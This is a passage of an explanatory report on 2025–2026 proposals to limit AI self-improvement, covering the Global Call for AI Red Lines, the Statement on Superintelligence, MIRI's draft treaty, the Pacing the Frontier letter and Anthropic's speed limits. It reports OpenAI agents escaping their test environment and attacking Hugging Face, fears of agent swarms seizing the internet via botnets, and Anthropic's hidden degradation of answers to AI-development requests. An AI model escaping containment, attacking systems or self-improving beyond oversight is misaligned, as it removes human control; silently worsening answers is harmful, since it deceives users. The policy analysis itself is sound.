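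Another commenter thought the line was too broad. Evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary candidate solutions to a problem and keep the best, contain self-replicating entities, and engineers have used them harmlessly for decades. Others replied that such programs stay inside the computer that runs them, unlike a virus that spreads across the internet. That reading is sensible, but the text does not require that a system be able to escape. One participant mentioned a paper that claimed frontier systems could already replicate themselves, but conceded that they could not yet do so at scale online. This participant considered self-improvement the true catastrophic risk and thought it was very close.

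### Three layers of enforcement

Since no global authority for AI exists, the organisers expect enforcement to combine three layers:

1. **An international treaty** would give countries the same binding rules, so that companies could not move to wherever the rules were weakest.
2. **National governments** would turn the treaty into domestic law. Their regulators would license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties.
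3. **An international verification body**, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write standard procedures for audits and check independently that systems from any company or country comply.

The organisers think the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes, which links government bodies that test AI, could help with the third layer. Their proposed verification body would go further than the audit in the Beijing statement, which would examine a country's regulations but not its laboratories.

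For self-improvement, however, testing a finished system would not be enough to establish whether a company had crossed the line. The tests might show that a model can improve itself, but an inspector would also have to know whether somebody had authorised it, and for what. That information is in the company's records, and the organisers do not discuss access to them.

One commenter criticised the FAQ for presenting the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, since that treaty had no means of verification and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it. An organiser replied that they knew about this problem, which was why the call refers to enforcement and verification, and offered to look into adding a caveat. In July 2026 the FAQ still cited the convention without one, but the organisers had added a better precedent, the Chemical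 Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The organisers also published a timetable. States would endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would lead a worldwide consultation and publish a clear list of red lines in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would consider a resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a group of willing countries would launch them. So even if everything had gone to plan, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026.

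### Workshops and the Athens Roundtable

In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries, with representatives from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere. They also spoke with diplomats from more than 20 countries. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines, participants in every workshop independently arrived at the same six areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

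Self-improvement is not one of the six areas, although it would fit under loss of control. The agreement is not fully independent, because the same campaign convened the workshops and five of the six areas closely match examples already in its FAQ by July 2026. The FAQ's examples on self-replication and termination address the sixth, loss of control.

The largest event in the account was the Athens Roundtable, which was held in London despite its name and brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's report on the closed discussions there, opens by claiming that some AI "applications, capabilities and behaviors" are unacceptable everywhere because they threaten large-scale, irreversible harm. This wording separates capabilities from behaviours, which the FAQ does not distinguish. For self-improvement, the distinction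 determines whether a company may keep a model that could improve itself but has not.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, introduced members to the Global Call in a webinar, *Extreme risks from AI*. The IPU described the call as a demand for categorical prohibitions on what AI systems "may be built or used to do", listed loss of human control over highly autonomous systems among four main concerns, and did not mention self-improvement.

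### From New Delhi to Geneva

The first step in the timetable failed. At the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments and highlighted only voluntary initiatives. Dawn reported that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the American signature as a sign that the text suited the companies more than the public.

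The second step was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July. It seems mainly to have widened participation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later reported that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) judged that the UN forum was advancing, but that China wanted to build alternative institutions. There is no sign that the dialogue produced the list of red lines the campaign had hoped for. In November Guterres was still asking countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems.

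### The General Assembly and the leaders' call

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had used the campaign's term, "red lines". Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) describes his appeal for common safety limits and independent verification.

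The most substantial initiative was "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published on 21 September. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, Støre had recruited support by text message, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes.

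Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the first signatories include 22 leaders, among them those of Germany, Spain, Singapore and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

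This institution resembles the third layer of the Global Call's enforcement scheme, but the leaders did not specify thresholds. Governments could still choose an AI system's ability to improve itself as one, though crossing it would lead to a meeting rather than a prohibition. The leaders' text is also not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at first. By November, 32 countries had joined, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, and 17 countries and ten AI developers had endorsed a separate call from a summit hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France.

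US opposition hardened. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Some American company heads were more open to international involvement. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued at the UN that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the Security Council could work towards an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban corresponds to another of the Global Call's examples and would not restrict how Anthropic develops its models.

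### The deadline

Governments were not on course to meet the end-of-2026 deadline when the year's last large meetings took place in November. Progress was slow even on autonomous weapons, an established subject and another of the campaign's examples. Guterres had wanted countries to start negotiating binding rules in 2026. After a week in Geneva, they agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The talks run by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Max Tegmark, who signed the Global Call, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for the fourteenth year.

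Two days later, on 23 November, Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. This would move the target to late 2027. The framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety institutions, and would not be a treaty either. Mottley said that participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the plan.

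Guterres repeated the request to the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted countries to agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and on the safeguards needed. He was more definite about weapons. He insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and he called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

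No government appears to have proposed a red line on self-improvement to other governments. The leaders' call and the plans from Bridgetown concern testing, standards, incident reporting and access to computing power. According to Reporter.gr, the countries pushing hardest for global rules mostly buy AI rather than host the companies that lead its development. Their interest in testing and access is therefore understandable. A limit on self-improvement would mainly bind laboratories in the United States and China, and neither country has signed the leaders' call.

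## The 2025 calls to ban superintelligence itself

An organiser of the Global Call defended its example of a ban on self-improvement as a way to stop the precursors of superintelligence. Other campaigners wanted to ban superintelligence itself, which could be reached in several ways, including self-improvement.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched the best-known call of this kind on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call. The institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories were scientists and other public figures, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence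 Ban* (2025).

By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The first signatories came from opposing political camps. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, alongside Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The institute's newsletter also lists Andrew Yao and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

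Neither the sentence nor the paragraph of context above it mentions self-improvement or automated AI research. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI systems without breaching the prohibition, as long as they did not build a superintelligence. The text also does not specify who would impose the prohibition or how anyone would check compliance.

The institute's statement defines superintelligence, in its context paragraph, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but its press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most such tasks. A system that beat everyone at two-thirds of cognitive tasks and did badly at the rest would meet only the press release's definition.

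The conditions for lifting the ban are equally vague. The institute does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. It did publish a US poll with the statement, in which 64 percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but the poll does not show this, because not everyone who dislikes the status quo or has no opinion opposes a race.

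Russell called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could cause human extinction. He said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

### The dispute over putting it into practice

The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, interpreted it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. This reading gives the ban some force before superintelligence exists, but it fits self-improvement badly. If each model builds a slightly better one and the tenth is a superintelligence, the proximate cause is the ninth model's work, so the first eight steps might be legal even though they made the ninth possible.

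Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any policy for carrying it out would be much less pleasant to sign, since it would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply demanded that nobody ever build superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the ban once there was evidence of safety, because he could not see how existing research could proceed under that rule.

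Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Tegmark replied to Ball that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour law is far easier to implement. The analogy justifies signing a principle first and working out the details later, but an inspector can check a child's age on a birth certificate, and no comparable document exists for a machine's intelligence.

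### The MIRI draft agreement

Three weeks after the statement, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty with the kind of detail that Ball had found missing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. In a version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues presented the treaty as what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice.

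The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Other states could join the agreement, and perhaps later the council.

Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so they add a presumption that any AI development exceeding the agreement's training limits without permission is an attempt to create superintelligence. Article I also commits states not to permit activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows which further step would produce it.

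### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures training in FLOP, as ControlAI's licences do, but sets much lower limits.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and estimated compute in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
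| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Runs in the middle band may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause them if a model shows worrying abilities. The body can also exempt activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, including runs above the 10²⁴ limit.

Several companies had already passed that limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but the lower limit on further training would prevent major changes to them. Scher and colleagues, like Miotti, treat compute as a proxy for abilities that nobody can confidently predict before training.

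The rules on chips would prevent developers from evading these limits. Within 120 days, each state would move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At realistic speeds, 16 chips take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a cluster just below the chip limit could therefore do small training runs in secret, but a forbidden run would take impractically long.

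Inspectors could use cameras in the declared facilities, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared computations to check that the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which allow a data centre to run a finished model but not to train a large one. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and states would need its permission to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

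### Which research the draft forbids

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the compute it needs
- methods for training models outside monitored facilities or avoiding the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
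- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this research into controlled research, which states must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. States also could not support banned research in other countries by funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

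Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think training limits would fail without such restrictions, for three reasons. The first is that better algorithms have steadily cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would produce a model as capable as a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces today. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

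The second reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make the limits ineffective with little warning. The third reason is that somebody might find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need, in which case limits on large training runs would not work at all.

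### Automated research in the draft

Article VIII bans research based on its subject, regardless of who or what does it, and doesn't mention AI systems that do AI research. The state would have to prevent an AI system from developing a much cheaper way to train general models, just as it would have to prevent a person from doing so. The fully closed loop would break the rule from its first round, even with human approval, so Article VIII is stricter than the Beijing line. It also covers chip design, which A Narrow Path exempts.

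Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect that AI capable of doing AI research could set off a feedback loop that produces far superhuman AI within months or a few years. They want to halt progress before AI can do that research. If it already could, rules on training would not be enough, because the AI could find more efficient algorithms just by running. Inspectors would also have to monitor what finished models were doing, which is more invasive and perhaps impossible.

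The draft relies on the judgement of Scher and colleagues that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. By 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, which weakens that judgement. A data centre that obeyed every training limit could run such a model to do part of the forbidden research. Slow connections between the chips would not prevent this, because they are meant to allow finished models to run.

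The training limits, like the compute thresholds in the Beijing statement, could miss an agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools. Article VIII might still cover such an agent because its list of examples is not exhaustive, but the examples concern training methods and chips. Under the commentary, the technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better and check that nobody is training models to automate AI research.

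### Checks on researchers

Each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work now. They could also place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to tell apart from forbidden projects. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because, although millions or tens of millions of people have basic AI skills, the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are probably critical.

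This count assumes that people do the research. If AI systems did most of it, a violation might involve only a handful of people, and their employment records would reveal little.

Whistleblowers would therefore be important. States would offer them and their families asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not bind them. Officials could also demand to inspect a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block inspections on its own territory. Both countries could still use their own intelligence services to look for violations.

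The draft allows sanctions, and then "protective actions", against states that break the rules and even against those that never joined. The protective actions include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. This gives Ball's fear of unchecked power some basis. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system but think an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

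They suggest that the halt might end once alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of success and there is consensus that its methods work. Their suggested criteria do not include public support, the statement's second condition.

### Aguirre's gates

Anthony Aguirre, co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, had proposed milder limits in March 2025. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would still allow powerful AI tools that lack one of these properties or remain under reliable human control.

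In his explanation of the danger, competition would push developers beyond human-level AI, but the most important force would be the AI's ability to improve itself. It could redesign its hardware, neural networks and the software around them if people asked it to or simply let it. He thinks people could still prevent this if a few organisations controlled such AI and felt no pressure to race.

Self-improvement has a much smaller place in his rules. He wants governments to prohibit the "runaway to superintelligence" and to manage other powerful AI through licences and strict liability, which makes companies pay for harm even without proof of negligence. He adds only in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid systems "that can autonomously self-improve", along with self-replicating and deliberately deceptive ones. This would ban a capability, but he does not define it or propose a test.

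Aguirre's main safeguards are two limits on compute. One caps the total that goes into a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit and more than anyone had used when he wrote. The other caps a model's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. The speed limit matters for automated research because it restricts how much thinking an AI can do in a day after training has ended. Whether it would restrain a laboratory running a million copies of one model depends on whether the copies count as a single system. Aguirre refers to a system of "connected neural networks", which suggests that cooperating copies would.

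Aguirre accepts that better algorithms could force governments to lower the caps, or make compute largely irrelevant, but he would not forbid the research that produces them. He also endorses A Narrow Path, but thinks its stricter prohibitions would need more political will than his own plan.

### Banning the outcome or the activity

Regulators enforcing a ban on superintelligence might have little warning. Aguirre points out that waiting until a system is finished is risky, because a company that has spent heavily on it will want to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it. Self-improvement could shorten the warning further, since a model that is still legal might build one that is banned.

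A ban on AI improving AI can take effect earlier than a ban on superintelligence, but it also forbids some harmless work. Suppose a hospital lets a language model redesign a small system that reads cancer scans. ControlAI's rule would forbid this because the language model plays a major role in improving another AI. The Statement on Superintelligence would not affect the hospital, and the MIRI draft would allow the work as a medical application. But ControlAI's ban would allow a researcher working without AI help to develop a much cheaper way to train general models, although that discovery might bring superintelligence closer than the hospital's work could.

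The MIRI draft covers automated researchers only by restricting human research as well, so turning an outcome ban into rules that inspectors can apply means restricting other work too. thezvi argued that people who consider superintelligence remote should not mind the statement, since any reasonable version would barely affect AI development for years. That is plausible for a ban that applies only to projects close to superintelligence, but the MIRI limits would stop the largest training runs immediately, even if superintelligence were still decades away.

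## The 2026 proposals to slow AI-driven AI research without banning it

The MIRI draft would halt the largest training runs immediately. In 2026, employees and leaders of the companies that do such runs proposed a milder approach they called pacing. They wanted the world to be able to slow AI-driven AI research, without banning it, if it became too fast to control.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

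On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. "The frontier" means the most advanced AI models. Shortly before, the public had learned that OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter's full text. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools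 needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter does not define "deliberately pace", but in context it means slowing development on purpose at all the leading companies together. It does not propose a speed limit, an event that would trigger one, or anyone to make the decision. The letter therefore imposes no restrictions, and asks for the means to enforce a slowdown that governments might later want. thezvi thought so many people could sign mainly because it asks for preparation for a slowdown rather than the slowdown itself.

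The letter's signatories differed on what a slowdown meant. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces comments that some of them left on the letter's website. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving effort into safety research without slowing research overall. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that the term needed much more clarity. Micah Carroll of OpenAI went furthest, saying that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

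Signatures grew to 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. On launch day, 533 of the signatories worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. They made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's, according to a count quoted by thezvi that uses LinkedIn headcounts. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what most employees think, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

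The US government had already shown that it could delay AI products. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But such controls do little to restrict research inside the laboratories, which was the signatories' concern.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too mild. He objected to its opening, which describes a dramatically better future as possible but not guaranteed. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not begin by praising the commute. He also thought that security measures would be useless once recursive self-improvement had properly started. thezvi agreed that the wording was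 soft but defended it as a way to win signatures. The organisers of the Global Call had left out the word "extinction" for the same reason.

### Who supports a ban, pacing or both

Several of the signatories had taken a position on earlier proposals.

| Person | Earlier position | Position on pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | Signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines | Signed the letter |
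| Wojciech Zaremba, co-founder of OpenAI | Signed the Global Call | Signed the letter |
| Sam Bowman, Anthropic | Signed the IDAIS statements from Venice and Shanghai | Signed the letter |
| Dean Ball, now at OpenAI | Called the Statement on Superintelligence counterproductive and silly | Signed the letter |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Thought that slowing AI in 2023 made little sense | Signed the letter and proposed his own plan |
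| thezvi, blogger | Signed the Statement on Superintelligence | Endorsed the letter |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | Signed the Statement on Superintelligence | Became more optimistic after the letter |

None of these people had dropped support for a ban in favor of pacing. Pachocki, Zaremba and Bowman had supported red lines in general, and the letter is compatible with red lines, since a government that can slow AI research can also stop it. Ball and Amodei had started out less supportive of restrictions. Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. He thought the United States and China could start without the rest of the world.

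The clearest division is between company leaders and outside scientists. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Hinton and Bengio had signed the Statement on Superintelligence by October 2025, but no leader of an AI company had. The pacing letter was for company employees, so the fact that Hinton and Bengio did not sign it is not evidence of their views.

Company leaders became more worried over the summer. The day after the letter came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

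### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan that same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, if it were as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

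He still thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not deceive people or act in the world well enough for researchers to learn from them. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models show real failures that researchers can investigate, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His case for pacing depends on researchers using that time well.

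Amodei defined pacing more precisely than the letter had. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. This does not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each leading AI company | Give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees |
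| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies | Seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified |

Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Because they would work inside the laboratory, they could read its records and talk to its staff, which most of the earlier proposals did not provide for. They would report on a dangerous project but have no power of their own to stop it.

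Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would adopt evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not affect the feedback loop inside the laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

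The other two steps depend on governments. Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree to slow down together, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging. Trump rejected a slowdown, and according to Alberto the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". One reason for the Chinese response was that the proposal also included tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead so that the United States could slow down without falling behind, which made the plan easier to support in Washington.

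Evaluators have received less access than originally promised. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators during the autumn, but thezvi reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had not given them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. This matters for any limit on automated research because a company's methods for speeding up AI research are among the secrets it most wants to keep.

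### The Institute for Progress report

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found the pacing letter's central term too vague to guide policy. IFP also tested three claims that the signatories make or imply.

**Companies are close to fully automating AI research.** IFP found evidence of rapid progress, especially in software engineering, and weaker evidence that AI is learning to choose which experiments are worth running. It could not establish that automation was already speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's own measurements suggested a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but those of Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. These conflicting results weaken Amodei's first reason for acting. Even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate, if the supply of good data or the difficulty of checking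 answers held it back.

IFP considered the dangers of automating AI research plausible but hard to measure. New abilities to attack computer systems or design viruses might arrive faster than defences. Models might improve faster than the methods for monitoring them. A company might also keep much better models for itself than it sold, and so gain power over everyone else.

IFP said that whether pacing is the right response depends on how governments do it. It proposed that they first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to making current AI more widely available, building applications such as AlphaFold, and working on safety or defences against AI-enabled attacks.

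A company might have thousands of agents designing experiments for its next model. After it crossed a threshold, it would use some of the chips running those agents to serve customers or test its safeguards instead. It could keep all its chips and continue training models. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today, so its version of pacing would slow the loop without stopping it. That would not satisfy people who want to prevent a particular result, such as the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence.

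IFP did not argue that current automation justifies such a response. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines in advance on the thresholds and the amount of human oversight required during automated research. This left CAISI to decide how much people have to do, a question the Beijing signatories had also left open when they required human "approval and assistance".

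Much of its 23-point programme concerns information. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. A federal bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports to the government on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate AI research, whereas a capability ban would prohibit such models.

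IFP also warned that without preparation, politicians might respond to public fear after an accident with crude measures such as a ban on data centres, which would block useful applications as well as risky research.

### Anthropic's limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had already tried to restrict AI-driven AI research through its products. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, which it had made less useful for certain requests about developing advanced language models, such as building the systems for a large training run or designing AI chips. It disclosed this in the model's system card, a document on the model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that recent models could accelerate their own development.

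The method angered people as much as the restriction. Fable 5 visibly passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a different model. For AI development requests, Anthropic hid the intervention, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. The intervention could change the user's prompt, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or add a small set of extra weights that made the answers worse. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened the model or the model could do no better.

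Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers to protect its developer's interests. Many researchers protested, and Anthropic walked back the policy.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected that Anthropic had restricted other people's use of its best model for AI development but not its own. He argued that a company that really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would instead stop using its top-ranked model for AI research and let everyone else use it. He believed that the frontier then could not advance. That does not quite follow, because a competitor could use the model to build a better one, and the restriction would apply to that competitor only afterwards. He was right, though, that Anthropic's rule did not limit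 automated research at the laboratory best placed to do it. Howard opposed slowing the process and wanted to open it to as many people as possible.

The episode also shows why it is hard to judge requests by their subject, since a student, a competitor and a safety researcher might all ask for help with the same training code. Anthropic estimated that few requests were affected, but users could not have challenged its mistakes if it had enforced the rule in secret.

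### The November speed limit

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had restricted itself, and proposed five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent the fully closed loop, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement. The fifth principle would give the pacing of the frontier a legal basis.

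The speed limit is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a new advanced model, a company could not use it to improve the abilities of future models. People would use the time to test the model before it helped build another. The only exceptions would be narrow ones for safety and alignment work, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). Regulators could extend the period. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

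Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For those two weeks, the policy matches the first half of Howard's suggestion, because a leading laboratory cannot use its newest model to get further ahead.

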